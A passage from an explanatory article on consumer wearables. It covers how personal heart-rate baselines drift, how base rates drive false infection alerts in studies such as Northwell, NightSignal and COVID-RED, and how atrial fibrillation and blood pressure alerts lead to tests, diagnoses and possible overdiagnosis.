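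A slower baseline would make the climb easier to see, but it would also take longer to adjust to a harmless change. The table compares the slow illness with a harmless, permanent rise of 7.3 beats, the average for orforglipron. For simplicity, it assumes this rise happens overnight and ignores ordinary night-to-night variation.

| Weight of each new night | Gap after 90 days of slow illness | Nights the harmless rise stays over 6 beats above baseline |
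|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 0.4 beats | 2 |
| 1/30 | 1.4 beats | 6 |
| 1/90 | 2.8 beats | 18 |
| 0 (fixed baseline) | 4.5 beats | All |

No weight does well in both columns. Even with a fixed baseline, the slow rise would take 120 days to reach 6 beats, and the medicine would trigger an alert every morning until then. NightSignal's running median has a related problem because it covers all nights so far and adapts more slowly as nights accumulate. After a year of wear, it can take most of another year to reach a new level.

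A CUSUM detects the slow illness better. With the 1/30 baseline, an allowance of 0.5 cancels the rise on average, but ordinary variation still pushes the running total over a limit of 4 about once every four weeks, compared with about once a year in a healthy user. The CUSUM would also react to a new medicine.

### Remedies and how they fail

Software can keep a fast baseline and a slow one and measure the gap between them. With weights of 1/7 and 1/90, the slow illness produces a gap of 1.5 beats in about seven weeks, which is 2 SDs if nights are independent. Comparing baselines is probably the best way to find a gradual change, but it doesn't show whether the change is harmful. The average response to semaglutide would produce the same gap within a week if it came all at once.

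**Excluding flagged days.** Leaving out feverish nights keeps a short illness from raising the baseline, but the baseline may then never adjust to a permanent change. It doesn't help with an illness that develops slowly, because few of those nights are flagged. It also understates how much the user's readings normally vary. Removing all nights more than 2 SDs from the mean shrinks the calculated SD by 12%, which narrows the limits and flags more nights. To let the baseline adjust to permanent changes, a developer can start including readings again after, say, ten flagged nights in a row, but an illness that lasts longer than that will then enter the baseline too.

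**Cycle-aware and seasonal models** compare day 26 of a menstrual cycle with earlier day 26s, or a Saturday with earlier Saturdays. They need several repeats of each cycle, which for a yearly pattern means several years of data, often from more than one device. They also fail when the pattern stops. If a woman starts taking the pill, the absence of her usual late-cycle rise will look like a drop. Jasinski and colleagues included only women with regular cycles, so their averages are a poor guide for anyone else. A predictable change may still matter to health. If a user's heart rate rises every Saturday because of heavy drinking, a weekend-aware baseline will make that rise look normal.

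**Change-point detection** looks for dates on which the average level shifted. In *Automated selection of changepoints using empirical P-values and trimming* (2022), Quinn, Chung and Glass applied it to the daily medians of a group of Fitbit users, reasoning that many people's bodies don't change on the same day. Their method adds possible dates until adding more no longer significantly improves the fit, then drops those that a straight line or a seasonal curve explains about as well.

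It found that median deep sleep fell by five to six hours after 19 July 2017, plainly because Fitbit changed its calculation. Some of the other dates matched updates or faults that users had reported online, and some matched no public report. Total sleep, which the researchers used as a check, showed no such shifts.

A company with thousands of users can do this easily, although updates that roll out over weeks make the date of the change harder to identify. It is harder with one person's data, where a sudden shift could come from a new watch, a new medicine or an illness. The method also needs data from after the change. In simulated data, it placed the start of a gradual rise 25 observations late.

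After a device change or a reported life event, the coach can reset the baseline. The user then has to wait as long as a new wearer for a new one, and an illness in the first nights can again distort it. Wearing the old and new watches together for a week or two would let the software estimate the difference between them and keep the old baseline, but many people trade in the old watch when they buy the new one.

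Pregnancy shows why resetting a baseline should not delete earlier data. *Biometrics of complete human pregnancy recorded by wearable devices* scored heart rate against each woman's values from before pregnancy, which kept changes throughout pregnancy visible. *Vagal pathways and heart rate variability in recovery after caesarean delivery* describes a study that lacked such values and so could not establish whether readings had returned to normal three months after birth. There is also no single right date for setting a new baseline. Williams, Lillis and Hansen (2026), in *Three Phenotypes of Maternal Heart Rate Adaptation During the First Postpartum Year*, followed 24 first-time mothers and found three different patterns of heart rate change after birth.

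### When to distrust the baseline

A coach can often detect that a baseline is unreliable without knowing what the user's true normal is. *From Biosignals to Bedside* recommends monitoring whether data arrive, whether alert rates shift and whether alerts still lead to anything useful. For a personal baseline, these are good reasons for distrust:

- The user changed devices, installed a major update or stopped wearing the device for some weeks, and the new baseline is not yet complete.
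- The user reports a pregnancy, a birth, a new medicine or a move to another time zone.
- Many users with the same software show the same jump within a few days.
- Far too many nights are outside the limits. At 2 SDs, a healthy user should have about one high night in six weeks, so five in two weeks mean that either the user has a lasting problem or the baseline is out of date.

In the first three cases, the coach should hold back alerts about small deviations until it has a new baseline. The last case is different because a lasting illness produces the same pattern. In that case, the coach should stop calling each night unusual, but it should not silently adopt the new level as the baseline. It can keep the old baseline for comparison and ask the user once whether something has changed.

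The coach's silence should also have limits. Alerts with fixed thresholds can continue because they don't depend on the baseline. A rise of 20 beats needs attention even in the first week with a new watch, because the average drifts measured in these studies are mostly below 8 beats. If a user asks in that week whether a 3-beat rise means anything, the coach should say that the watch is too new to tell.

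## How often alerts are false

Even with an up-to-date baseline, how often alerts are false depends on the detector, how rare the condition is, and how often the software checks for it.

### From base rate to predictive value

Take a detector that looks for respiratory infections, and let p be the base rate, here the share of user-days on which an infection is starting. Over N user-days, the detector produces

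true alerts = N × p × sensitivity

false alerts = N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the positive predictive value, and N cancels out:

positive predictive value = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

If users catch slightly more than one infection a year, an infection starts on about 300 of every 100,000 user-days. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% would send 240 true alerts and 1,994 false ones over those days, a positive predictive value of 11%.

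Even if the detector caught every infection, the predictive value would rise only to 13%. To reach 50%, the developer would have to cut false alerts from 2% of healthy days to 0.24%, or about one every 14 months for each user. A daily infection check with the 92.3% specificity of Apple's hypertension notification would produce 97 false alerts out of every 100. Apple's notification is right much more often because undiagnosed hypertension is far more common than a new infection on any given day.

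The base rate also changes with the season and the user's circumstances. In a winter wave with five times as many infections, the same detector would have a predictive value of 38%. Odds make it easy to work out such changes:

odds after an alert = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

An alert from this detector multiplies the odds of infection by 0.80 / 0.02, or 40. If a user's partner has just come down with flu, the user's own chance of infection might be 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. An alert raises those odds to 40 to 9, a probability of 82%. If the same sensor data came from a user with no known exposure, the alert would probably be false.

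### Checking several metrics every night

In the earlier example of five independent metrics with limits of 2 SDs, each metric stays within its limits on 95.45% of normal nights, so all five stay within them on 79.2% (0.9545⁵). At least one metric falls outside its limits on the other 20.8%, or about 76 nights a year for a healthy user.

Exactly one metric is outside its limits on 18.9% of nights (5 × 0.0455 × 0.9545⁴). Requiring two metrics to deviate together removes the alerts on these nights and leaves false alerts on about 7 nights a year.

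But metrics from the same body are not independent. A warm bedroom can raise heart rate and skin temperature and lower HRV on the same night. Correlation clusters deviations, so fewer nights have any deviation but more of those nights have several. The table shows how many normal nights a year each rule would flag. The middle column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of metrics.

| Rule | Independent metrics | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
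|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five outside 2 SDs | 76 | 61 | 17 |
| At least two of five outside 2 SDs | 7 | 15 | 17 |

A moderate correlation thus doubles the number of nights that pass the stricter rule. If a user has one infection a year and the rule detects it, about one in eight alerts is real when the metrics are independent, and about one in sixteen when they are correlated. Some of the 15 false alerts will fall on consecutive nights, so a coach that sends one message per run of unusual nights will send somewhat fewer of them.

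More sensors mean more false alerts. With ten independent metrics, at least two are outside their limits on 7% of normal nights, or 27 nights a year. A developer who wants to keep alerts on single metrics could widen the limits instead. With five independent metrics, keeping chance alerts to one a year requires limits of about 3.5 SDs. For a user whose resting heart rate has an SD of 3 beats per minute, the coach would then ignore any rise of less than 10 beats, including many caused by infections.

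### Alerts in everyday use

In 2022, Google and Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, tested the Fitbit infection algorithm on Northwell's staff. Esmaeilpour and colleagues report that 470 people completed the 16-week study with enough data to receive predictions. Of the algorithm's 27,636 daily predictions, 665 were positive and led to an alert. The researchers asked everyone who received an alert to take a lab test for a panel of respiratory viruses.

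Participants took a test after 512 of the 665 alerts, and 63 alerts coincided with a confirmed infection. These infections were 28 laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 cases, 34 other respiratory infections and one COVID-19 case found with a home test. Across all 665 alerts, the predictive value was therefore 4% for laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 and just under 10% for any respiratory infection.

The false-positive rate was about 2% of daily predictions. Someone who wore the watch every night would get eight or nine alerts a year, and on average fewer than one would coincide with a confirmed infection. The false alerts were unevenly spread. Of the 470 participants, 172 had none, and one had eight in 102 days of predictions.

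The formula reproduces the 4% when the base rate is calculated from the days with predictions. Participants had 31 laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 infections in 27,636 such days, a base rate of 0.11%, and the algorithm detected 28 of the infections. The study's published incidence, 198 cases per 100,000 people per week, would give a predictive value of only about 1%. That incidence matches 31 cases among 559 people over the study's 28 calendar weeks, but each person took part for 16 weeks, and those with predictions had them on an average of only 59 days. A developer comparing predictive values between studies has to check that the base rates cover the same days as the alerts.

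After each alert, the system sent no more for five days, whatever the algorithm found, to spare people repeated tests. A week-long episode could therefore count as one or two alerts instead of seven. The 2% is the rate of new alerts, so the share of days on which the algorithm detected something unusual may have been higher. The pause could also delay an alert about an illness. If a participant triggered an alert by drinking at a wedding and also caught a cold there, the system would not have sent a second alert until the pause ended. The pauses could have covered up to 12% of the days with predictions.

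Esmaeilpour and colleagues counted the 153 alerts without a follow-up test as false. Among the 512 alerts with a test, 12% coincided with an infection. People who felt ill had more reason to get tested, so the true share of alerts that coincided with a respiratory infection is probably between 9.5% and 12%. Even if all 153 people had been infected, two-thirds of the alerts would still have been false.

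Stanford's NightSignal study counted days rather than new alerts. Participants saw each day marked green or red in a calendar. In periods with no known COVID-19, Alavi and colleagues found 12,186 red days and 87,124 green ones, a specificity of 87.7%. About one in eight of those days was red, which is equivalent to about 45 days a year. In a survey, 73% of those who received alerts found the frequency acceptable, but the alerts came without push notifications and so did not interrupt them.

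At that rate, an uninfected person should have 2.6 red days in 21 days. But the same paper reports an average of 1.30 red alerts per 21 days for people who tested negative for COVID-19 and 1.09 for people who never reported a test. The main text does not explain the gap, but two differences in counting could produce it.

The specificity pools all days, so people with long records count for more. If one person has 200 days of data, 20% of them red, and four people have 25 days each, 4% of them red, then 14.7% of the pooled days are red, or 3.1 in three weeks. Averaging the five people's rates gives 7.2%, or 1.5 in three weeks. Missing data could have the same effect if the 21-day windows included nights when the person did not wear the watch, because those nights could not turn red. The pooled rate better predicts how many alerts a company will send in total, while the average per person is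 closer to what one user can expect.

*Real-time Alerting System for COVID-19 Using Wearable Data* (Alavi, Bogu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports 4,217 runs of at least two red days. Only 51, about 1%, fell in a period of COVID-19 illness. Participants recorded a possible explanation for 678 runs, and the causes of the other 84% are unknown.

The Garmin study by Gaur produced far fewer alarms, with 29 raised risk scores among 59 people in eight months. Twelve coincided with a report of symptoms or illness, 13 with a report of no symptoms and four with no report. The match rate among the 25 scores with a report was 48%, compared with Northwell's 10%, but the Garmin study counted any symptom as a match, including a headache, tiredness or an allergy, and required no diagnostic test. The 48% is hard to judge without knowing how often the same people reported symptoms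 on ordinary days.

The threshold in that study had produced no false alarms in the earlier influenza experiment, but over eight months of ordinary life it produced at least 13 alarms in people without symptoms. Some of those people may have had an infection they did not notice.

### Why reported detection rates are too high

This many false alerts would be easier to accept if the detectors caught nearly every infection. The Northwell algorithm detected 28 of 31 laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 cases (90%), but the true detection rate may be lower. The study mainly tested people who had received an alert, and the researchers learned of a missed infection only if the person took a test for some other reason and reported the result.

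Suppose 100 people catch COVID-19 and the algorithm flags 50 of them. If 80% of the flagged people get tested, the study has 40 confirmed infections. If 10% of the other 50 happen to get tested and report the result, it has five more. The algorithm then appears to have detected 40 of 45 infections, or 89%, even though it missed half of the 100.

Home tests suggest how large this distortion was at Northwell. Participants reported 14 positive home tests for COVID-19, and only one followed an alert. Including these tests lowers the detection rate for COVID-19 from 90% to 64%, and the rate for all respiratory infections from 94% to 79%. Participants may have misreported the dates of some home tests, which would make the algorithm look worse than it was. But an earlier evaluation of the same algorithm, based on users' own reports of past infections, found a sensitivity of 43%.

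Some detections also happen by chance. Esmaeilpour and colleagues counted an infection as detected if an alert came within eight days before the positive test. By that definition, an algorithm that sent alerts at random, but just as often, would detect about 18% of infections.

Luck probably played a larger part at Stanford, where the window was 21 days. NightSignal raised a red alert at or before the first symptoms in 53 of 66 people with symptoms, and at or before diagnosis in 14 of 18 people without any. That is 67 of 84 people, or 80%. Fifty of the 84 had tested positive before they enrolled, so the researchers ran the algorithm on their old data.

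But uninfected people also have red days. They had between 1.1 and 2.6 in three weeks, depending on the method of counting, and the annotated runs of people who tested negative lasted 3.5 days on average. If all red days came in runs of that length, between a quarter and a half of all 21-day windows would contain a run by chance. With c as the share of windows that contain a chance alert, the detection rate without luck is

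(0.80 − c) / (1 − c)

This gives a rough estimate of 58% to 73%, which shows why a long detection window makes an algorithm that sends many alerts look better than it is.

### Prospective trials since 2024

A large Dutch trial, COVID-RED, looked for missed infections by testing participants' blood for antibodies, a sign of past infection, whether or not they had received an alert. The 17,825 participants wore a sensor bracelet at night and reported their symptoms each day (Zwiers, Brakenhoff and colleagues, 2025, *Remote early detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a wearable-based algorithm*). The app based its alerts on both bracelet data and symptoms in one condition, and on symptoms alone in the other. Each participant was due to spend three months in each condition, in random order.

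The main results come from the second three-month period in 2021 and from the 3,811 people who supplied enough data.

| | Bracelet and symptoms | Symptoms alone |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one alert | 1,905 of 1,920 | 674 of 1,891 |
| Infected among people with an alert | 128 (6.7%) | 51 (7.6%) |
| Infected among people without an alert | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 59 of 1,217 (4.8%) |

The bracelet algorithm had a sensitivity of 99.2% over the three months, but only because it sent an alert to almost everyone. Its predictive value was the same as the base rate, so an alert gave no information about whether a person had caught COVID-19 in that period. Alerts based on symptoms were slightly informative but missed more than half of the infections.

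The bracelet algorithm also appeared to give earlier warning. Its first alert came a median of seven days before a positive test, compared with zero days for symptoms alone. But the researchers searched only the week before the test, so seven days was the maximum. In a separate analysis of a small group of participants, the algorithm flagged 50% to 62% of uninfected days. An algorithm that flagged half of all days at random would flag the first day of any given week half the time. Zwiers and colleagues acknowledge that false alerts contributed to the early warnings. The developers had put sensitivity ahead of specificity to catch infections without symptoms, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts.

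The blood tests detected many infections that people had overlooked. Of 129 people in the bracelet condition who became infected, only 27 entered the analysis that required a positive diagnostic test. Studies that rely on participants to report their own tests, as the Stanford and Northwell studies partly did, have probably missed many infections. Their detection rates may therefore be too high, and some of the alerts they counted as false may have been correct.

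A stricter rule reduces the number of alerts, but the remaining ones may still be false. In *Feasibility of wearable sensor signals and self-reported symptoms to prompt at-home testing*, Quer, Coughlin and colleagues (2024) sent a sensor-based alert only if a person's resting heart rate was more than 1.5 SDs above baseline on at least one of the previous three days and their sleep had increased or their activity had fallen by 2 SDs. Each of the 149 people eligible for alerts could receive at most one, triggered by sensor data or by reported symptoms, and 26 received one based on sensor data. Seventeen of the 26 never reported any symptoms, and only six took the home test they were prompted to take, too few to estimate a predictive value.

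That trial cites a predictive value of 50% from earlier work on its algorithm. The earlier study, *Passive detection of COVID-19 with wearable sensors and explainable machine learning algorithms* (Gadaleta, Radin and colleagues, 2021), included 1,118 participants who reported a positive COVID-19 test and 7,032 who reported a negative one. If the 50% came from a group with that mix, the odds of infection were about 1 to 6 before the algorithm was applied, and a positive prediction multiplied them by about six. On an ordinary day with a base rate of 0.3%, the same multiplier gives a predictive value of about 2%.

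Experiments that infect people on purpose have an even more artificial base rate. According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, researchers gave 55 healthy adults a live flu vaccine to imitate an infection and monitored them for 12 days with a smart ring, a watch and a shirt. McGill University (2025) reports that the resulting system detected the inflammatory response with 90% sensitivity. Because every participant received the vaccine on a known date, the experiment cannot show how many false alerts the system would send in an ordinary year.

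Alerts are more likely to be correct for people who are already ill, because the events they predict are more common. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 67 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. A model that used Fitbit data, air quality and symptom reports predicted sudden flare-ups within seven days with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 90.4%. The patients had 25 flare-ups in an average of four months, or about one in every 47 patient-weeks. If the sensitivity and specificity apply to weeks, 18% of alerts would be correct, a higher share than Northwell's despite a much lower specificity. The review notes that 25 flare-ups are too few to estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity precisely.

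### What counts as a false alert

Most of these studies count an alert as false if no infection turns up, even if alcohol, stress, travel or hard exercise changed the readings. Alavi and colleagues found 1.4 times as many red alerts over the winter holidays as at other times of year, possibly for these reasons. Respiratory infections are also more common in that season, which raises the share of alerts that are true, but extra false alerts over the holidays may offset some of that gain.

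Northwell participants completed a questionnaire after 569 of their 665 alerts. The table shows how the predictive value changes with the definition of a correct alert.

| An alert is correct if it coincides with | Alerts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 | 28 of 665 | 4% |
| Any confirmed respiratory infection | 63 of 665 | 9% |
| Any illness or medical cause, including vaccination and recovery from surgery | 91 of 569 | 16% |
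| Any reported physical or emotional cause | 362 of 569 | 64% |

Whether an alert counts as false depends on what it reports. An alert that reports only a raised heart rate is correct, but a user who remembers drinking three glasses of wine learns little from it. Esmaeilpour and colleagues estimate that participants could easily have attributed 48% of the alerts to causes such as stress, poor sleep, exercise and alcohol. A developer could therefore report both how often the condition named in an alert is present and how often the alert tells users something they didn't already know.

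A coach with information about these causes could hold back the alerts they explain. Without those 271 alerts, 298 of the 569 would remain, and the predictive value for respiratory infections would rise from 11% to 21%. That is a best case, because the study assigned each alert a single cause and chose infection whenever one was confirmed. The 63 people with confirmed infections therefore probably include some who had also slept badly or felt stressed. A coach that held back every alert that followed a bad night's sleep would miss some of these infections, especially as an infection can itself disturb sleep.

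Symptoms separate true alerts from false ones better. Among participants with a confirmed respiratory infection, 70% reported a cough, a sore throat or a runny nose within ten days of the test, compared with 9% of those whose test after an alert was negative. If these rates held for the 512 alerts with a test, about 52% of the alerts accompanied by symptoms would be true. However, the symptoms could appear up to ten days after the test, too late to help a coach decide on the morning of the alert. Users who already have a sore throat also have less need for an alert that they may be ill.

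The 64% in the table's last row is the least reliable figure. People who have just received an alert are likely to search their memory for a reason, and many would report stress or a bad night on any ordinary day. People reported stress for 16% of the alerts with a questionnaire. If the same people also reported stress on 16% of days without an alert, stress would explain none of the alerts. To check, researchers would have to send the same questionnaire on randomly chosen days without an alert and compare the answers.

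## Tests, diagnoses and overdiagnosis after an alert

An alert can improve health only if someone acts on it, which usually means an appointment, a test, a diagnosis and then treatment. Many people who get an alert do not complete all these steps, and some who do gain nothing.

### From alert to treatment

Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026), in *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, tracked what happened after alerts for possible atrial fibrillation (AF) in Japan. The participants were at least 60 years old, took medicine for high blood pressure and had no AF diagnosis. For three months they used a home blood pressure monitor that also recorded a 30-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. After a "possible AF" reading, the app advised them to consult a doctor, but nobody contacted them to check whether they had.

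| Step within three months | People |
|---|---|
| Received at least one alert | 1,700 of 3,820 |
| Visited a health care facility because of it | 399 |
| Had further tests, or a doctor's advice to have them | 289 |
| Received a new AF diagnosis | 35 |
| Started a drug to prevent blood clots | 18 |

Cardiologists reviewed the recordings and confirmed AF in 220 of the 1,700 people, or 13%, so most of those who ignored an alert did not miss an AF diagnosis. But many people with confirmed AF also ignored their alerts. Kakei and colleagues report that 105 of the 220 still had no diagnosis after a year. That figure is uncertain because 44 of the 220 did not return the 12-month questionnaire, and because it was calculated by subtracting the number of people who reported a diagnosis from 220, which assumes that all of them were among the 220.

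People without palpitations on the day of the alert had about half the odds of seeing a doctor compared with people who had them. Yet an alert is supposed to help people without palpitations most, because those with palpitations already have a reason to seek care.

Every step after an alert can cause harm. The alert may cause worry, the appointment takes time and money, and a test can give a wrong result or turn up something unrelated that needs its own tests. Treatment has side effects. Anticoagulants, the usual drugs for AF, prevent strokes by reducing clotting, but they also cause bleeding. Most of the benefit comes only at the last step, when a treatment or a change of habits prevents something worse. In the Japanese study, 11 people saw a doctor for every one who received an AF diagnosis in the first three months, and only half of those diagnosed had started an anticoagulant by then.

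### False alarms and overdiagnosis

Further testing can expose a false alarm, such as a hypertension alert followed by a week of normal cuff readings.

Further testing cannot reveal an overdiagnosis, because the condition is real and the test confirms it. Suppose a watch alerts a 70-year-old man, an ECG shows AF, and he takes an anticoagulant for 15 years without having a stroke. The drug may have prevented a stroke, or he might never have had one even without it. His medical record would look the same either way. He, his doctor and anyone collecting stories of lives saved by wearables will probably credit the watch.

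Researchers can therefore measure overdiagnosis only by comparing groups. They randomly assign some people to screening and others to usual care, then count diagnoses and harmful outcomes in both. At first, the screened group will have more diagnoses. Some of these are merely early, and the other group will catch up as symptoms appear. If the gap persists for years after screening has stopped, it consists mostly of diagnoses that would never have come to light without screening. The share of overdiagnosed cases is then roughly

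(diagnoses with screening − diagnoses without) / diagnoses with screening

where both groups are the same size. A short follow-up makes this share too high because it counts early diagnoses as unnecessary ones. Researchers also have to compare outcomes such as strokes and deaths, since a large gap in diagnoses with no gap in outcomes suggests that the extra diagnoses did little good.

### Atrial fibrillation alerts in the large heart studies

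Apple and Fitbit each tested AF alerts on more than 400,000 device owners, and published the results in 2019 and 2022. The figures below come from Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*

| | Apple Heart Study | Fitbit Heart Study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 419,297 | 455,699 |
| Median monitoring time | 4 months | 4 months |
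| Received an alert | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Received an alert, age 65 and over | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Returned an ECG patch, among those alerted | 20.8% | 22.4% |
| AF on the patch, among those returned | About a third | About a third |

More than the confirmed third of alerts may have been correct. Participants wore the patch for a week some time after the alert, and AF comes and goes, so a clean patch doesn't prove that the alert was false. Apple's researchers compared irregular pulse notifications with ECG recordings and found that 84% of the notifications were consistent with AF (Hudock, Hughes and colleagues, 2024, *Wearable health monitoring*). Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the four in five alerted people whose patches were never returned.

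Published accuracy figures can't fill this gap. Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, pooled 26 studies and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%. But about 11% of the people in those studies had AF, many were hospital or heart patients, and many studies tested a single ECG that the wearer chose to record. If 3% of healthy wearers got a false alert, the Apple study would have produced at least 12,000 alerts instead of 2,161. Background alerts are much rarer because the watch requires repeated irregular readings, which also makes it miss more cases of AF.

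In the Apple study, the watch checked one minute of pulse data every two hours. After an irregular reading it checked every 15 minutes, and it sent an alert when five of six readings were irregular. Johnson and colleagues calculate that continuous AF would have to last about an hour and a quarter to trigger an alert. In the Fitbit study, only 68% of people whose patch recorded AF got a notification during the AF. Uhe (2026) reports in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* that detection in patients with a recent stroke depended largely on how long episodes lasted and how much the patients wore the watch. Even short episodes may matter for these patients, so a coach should not treat the absence of an alert as evidence against AF.

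Even a correct alert often reaches someone with little to gain from it. People with newly detected AF in the Apple study had a mean age of 59. Doctors typically recommend anticoagulants once a patient's estimated stroke risk reaches 2% a year, and Johnson and colleagues think many of these patients had too low a stroke risk to benefit from the drugs.

Johnson and colleagues also worry about the load on clinics. If 0.8% of the world's 560 million smartwatch owners got an alert and each wore a patch for a week, clinics would have to analyse 31 million days of ECG recordings. They expect this to confirm 3.5 million cases of AF, but if a third of the patches showed AF, as in the two studies, the number would be about 1.5 million. Even a third is a higher yield than in ordinary practice, where a week of monitoring finds AF in 9% to 10% of patients. The objection therefore has to be that the diagnoses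 would benefit these patients less. Finding AF in a recent stroke patient is more likely to prevent a stroke than finding it in a healthy 50-year-old.

### Whether finding more AF prevents strokes

The Danish LOOP trial looked for AF much more thoroughly than any watch does. It included about 6,000 people aged 70 to 90 with additional cardiovascular risk factors, according to *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol of a later British trial. A quarter of them received an implantable loop recorder, a small heart monitor under the skin, for up to three years. The others had usual care. The review *Opportunistic and systematic screening for atrial fibrillation in adults* gives these results:

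| | Loop recorder (1,501 people) | Usual care (4,503 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AF diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started an anticoagulant | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke or a clot blocking another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% |

For every 1,000 people monitored, there were 196 extra diagnoses, 165 extra people on anticoagulants and 11 fewer strokes or other clots. Barrera and colleagues note that the fall in strokes was not statistically significant. A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 24 fewer events per 1,000 people to one more.

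LOOP's results are therefore compatible with either no benefit or a worthwhile one. If the 11 fewer events were a real effect, about 15 extra people would have to take an anticoagulant to prevent each one. The benefit could still outweigh the harm, depending on how many of the 15 had a serious bleed.

Up to 62% of the diagnoses in the monitored group were overdiagnoses, according to the formula above. The true share is probably lower, because some people in the usual-care group would have received a diagnosis later. But even if the stroke figures are read favourably, there were 18 extra diagnoses for every event prevented.

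One explanation is that AF found by searching is milder than AF found through symptoms. A loop recorder picks up episodes of a few minutes that would otherwise go unnoticed, and these probably carry less risk. More intensive monitoring also finds more AF. In recent trials that used a handheld ECG for one-off checks, screening did not increase AF diagnoses, according to the *AMALFI* protocol. Two weeks of twice-daily recordings found new AF in 3.0% of Swedes aged 75 and 76, while up to three years of implanted monitoring found it in nearly a third of the LOOP group. The differences between these two populations are far too small to explain the tenfold gap.

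The Swedish trial, STROKESTOP, is also the best evidence in favour of screening. People invited to screening had slightly fewer strokes, clots, serious bleeds and deaths combined than those not invited. *Recent-onset atrial fibrillation*, a review, puts the reduction at 4%. It describes most other trials as neutral, but adds that meta-analyses found a small, significant fall in strokes. Because STROKESTOP counted bleeds as well as strokes, its result is a small net benefit. The trial studied a single age group in which stroke risk is high.

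Since a watch mostly finds longer episodes, its alerts might lead to less overdiagnosis than those from a loop recorder. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) describes EQUAL, the first randomised trial to test this in older people at high risk of stroke. The researchers randomly assigned 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over to six months with an Apple Watch or to standard care. A telemonitoring team reviewed the watch's ECGs within 24 hours. New AF was detected in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the control group.

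TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that 17 of the 37 patients with at least one watch ECG initially labelled AF turned out not to have it. More than half of the AF cases in the watch group caused no symptoms, and every patient with a diagnosis started an anticoagulant. The watch group had one stroke and one cardiovascular death, and the control group had two heart attacks. Emergency visits were slightly less common with the watch (5.9% against 8.3%), which could easily be chance.

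EQUAL shows that a watch leads to more diagnoses and more treatment when a clinical team supports its use. With only one stroke recorded, it was far too small to show whether patients were better off. LOOP was inconclusive even with more than 300 strokes and other clots to compare.

EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, a more hopeful commentary on EQUAL, argues that early detection isn't overdiagnosis when earlier treatment meaningfully reduces risk. That definition is right, and earlier treatment is most likely to reduce risk in high-risk patients like those in EQUAL. But EQUAL doesn't establish whether treatment reduces risk in people whose AF only a watch would have found.

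*Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) concludes that wearables increase AF detection, anticoagulant use and bleeding, but have inconsistent effects on strokes and deaths. It suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may have the best balance of benefit and risk, because bleeding becomes a greater concern after 75.

Heartline, a much larger American trial, is better able to answer this question. According to *The Heartline Experience*, it enrolled 34,244 people aged 65 or over and randomly assigned three of every four to an Apple Watch. The trial covers diagnosis, treatment and clinical outcomes, and its investigators planned to present results in March 2026.

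### Health care use by people with wearables

Outside trials, researchers have compared patients who use wearables with patients who don't. Wang, Nielsen and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use*, searched the records of 16,320 patients with AF at University of Utah Health and found 348 whose medical notes showed wearable use. After exclusions, they matched 125 of these users with 500 similar patients whose notes mentioned no wearable, so the comparison covers only 625 of the 16,320 patients.

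Over the next 90 days, the wearable users scored slightly higher on a scale of AF-related health care use (3.55 against 3.27). The clearest difference was in ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop the irregular rhythm. In the wearable group, 17.6% had one, compared with 7.4% of the others. Average pulse rates were almost identical, at 75.0 and 75.8 beats per minute.

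The study can't establish that the wearables led to pointless procedures. Doctors are more likely to mention a watch when its readings prompted the visit. Patients with troublesome AF also have more reason to buy a watch and to want an ablation, and matching on age, drugs and past procedures would not fully remove that difference. Pulse rate is also a poor measure of success, since an ablation can relieve symptoms and reduce time in AF without changing a patient's average pulse. The cohort provides fair evidence that wearable users with AF get more care, but only weak evidence on whether the extra care is worthwhile.

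Hudock and colleagues summarise a smaller study of 264 patients whose visit notes mentioned an Apple Watch. Only 11.4% of the visits led to a heart or circulation diagnosis that a doctor could act on. Among patients with symptoms, about one in seven received such a diagnosis. The most common test was an ordinary ECG, which is quick and painless, so a visit that led to no such diagnosis was often only a modest burden.

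The best case for wearables comes from a randomised trial in patients who had already had an ablation. Patients who recorded ECGs with an Apple Watch learned that their arrhythmia had returned after a median of 116 days, compared with 132 days under standard care. The American College of Cardiology's *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow Up Post AFib Ablation* (2026) reports that the Apple Watch group also had fewer than half as many unplanned hospital admissions, an outcome that patients care about.

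Success was more likely because the patients had a known condition that was likely to come back, their doctors knew what to do if it did, and the patients took the recordings themselves. The trial therefore supports giving such patients a working ECG and a plan more directly than it supports unprompted alerts to people who feel well.

### Blood pressure alerts and a missing alert

Apple tested its hypertension notification on people without a previous diagnosis, comparing 30 days of watch data with home cuff readings. Apple reports that 241 of 585 people with hypertension got an alert, a sensitivity of 41.2%. An AAFP article gives the count as 214, but that would be 36.6%, so the article evidently swapped two digits. Among 1,278 people without hypertension, 1,179 got no alert, a specificity of 92.3%. PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, lists slightly different counts with almost the same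 rates. It also reports that the feature needed a sensitivity of only 30% to pass.

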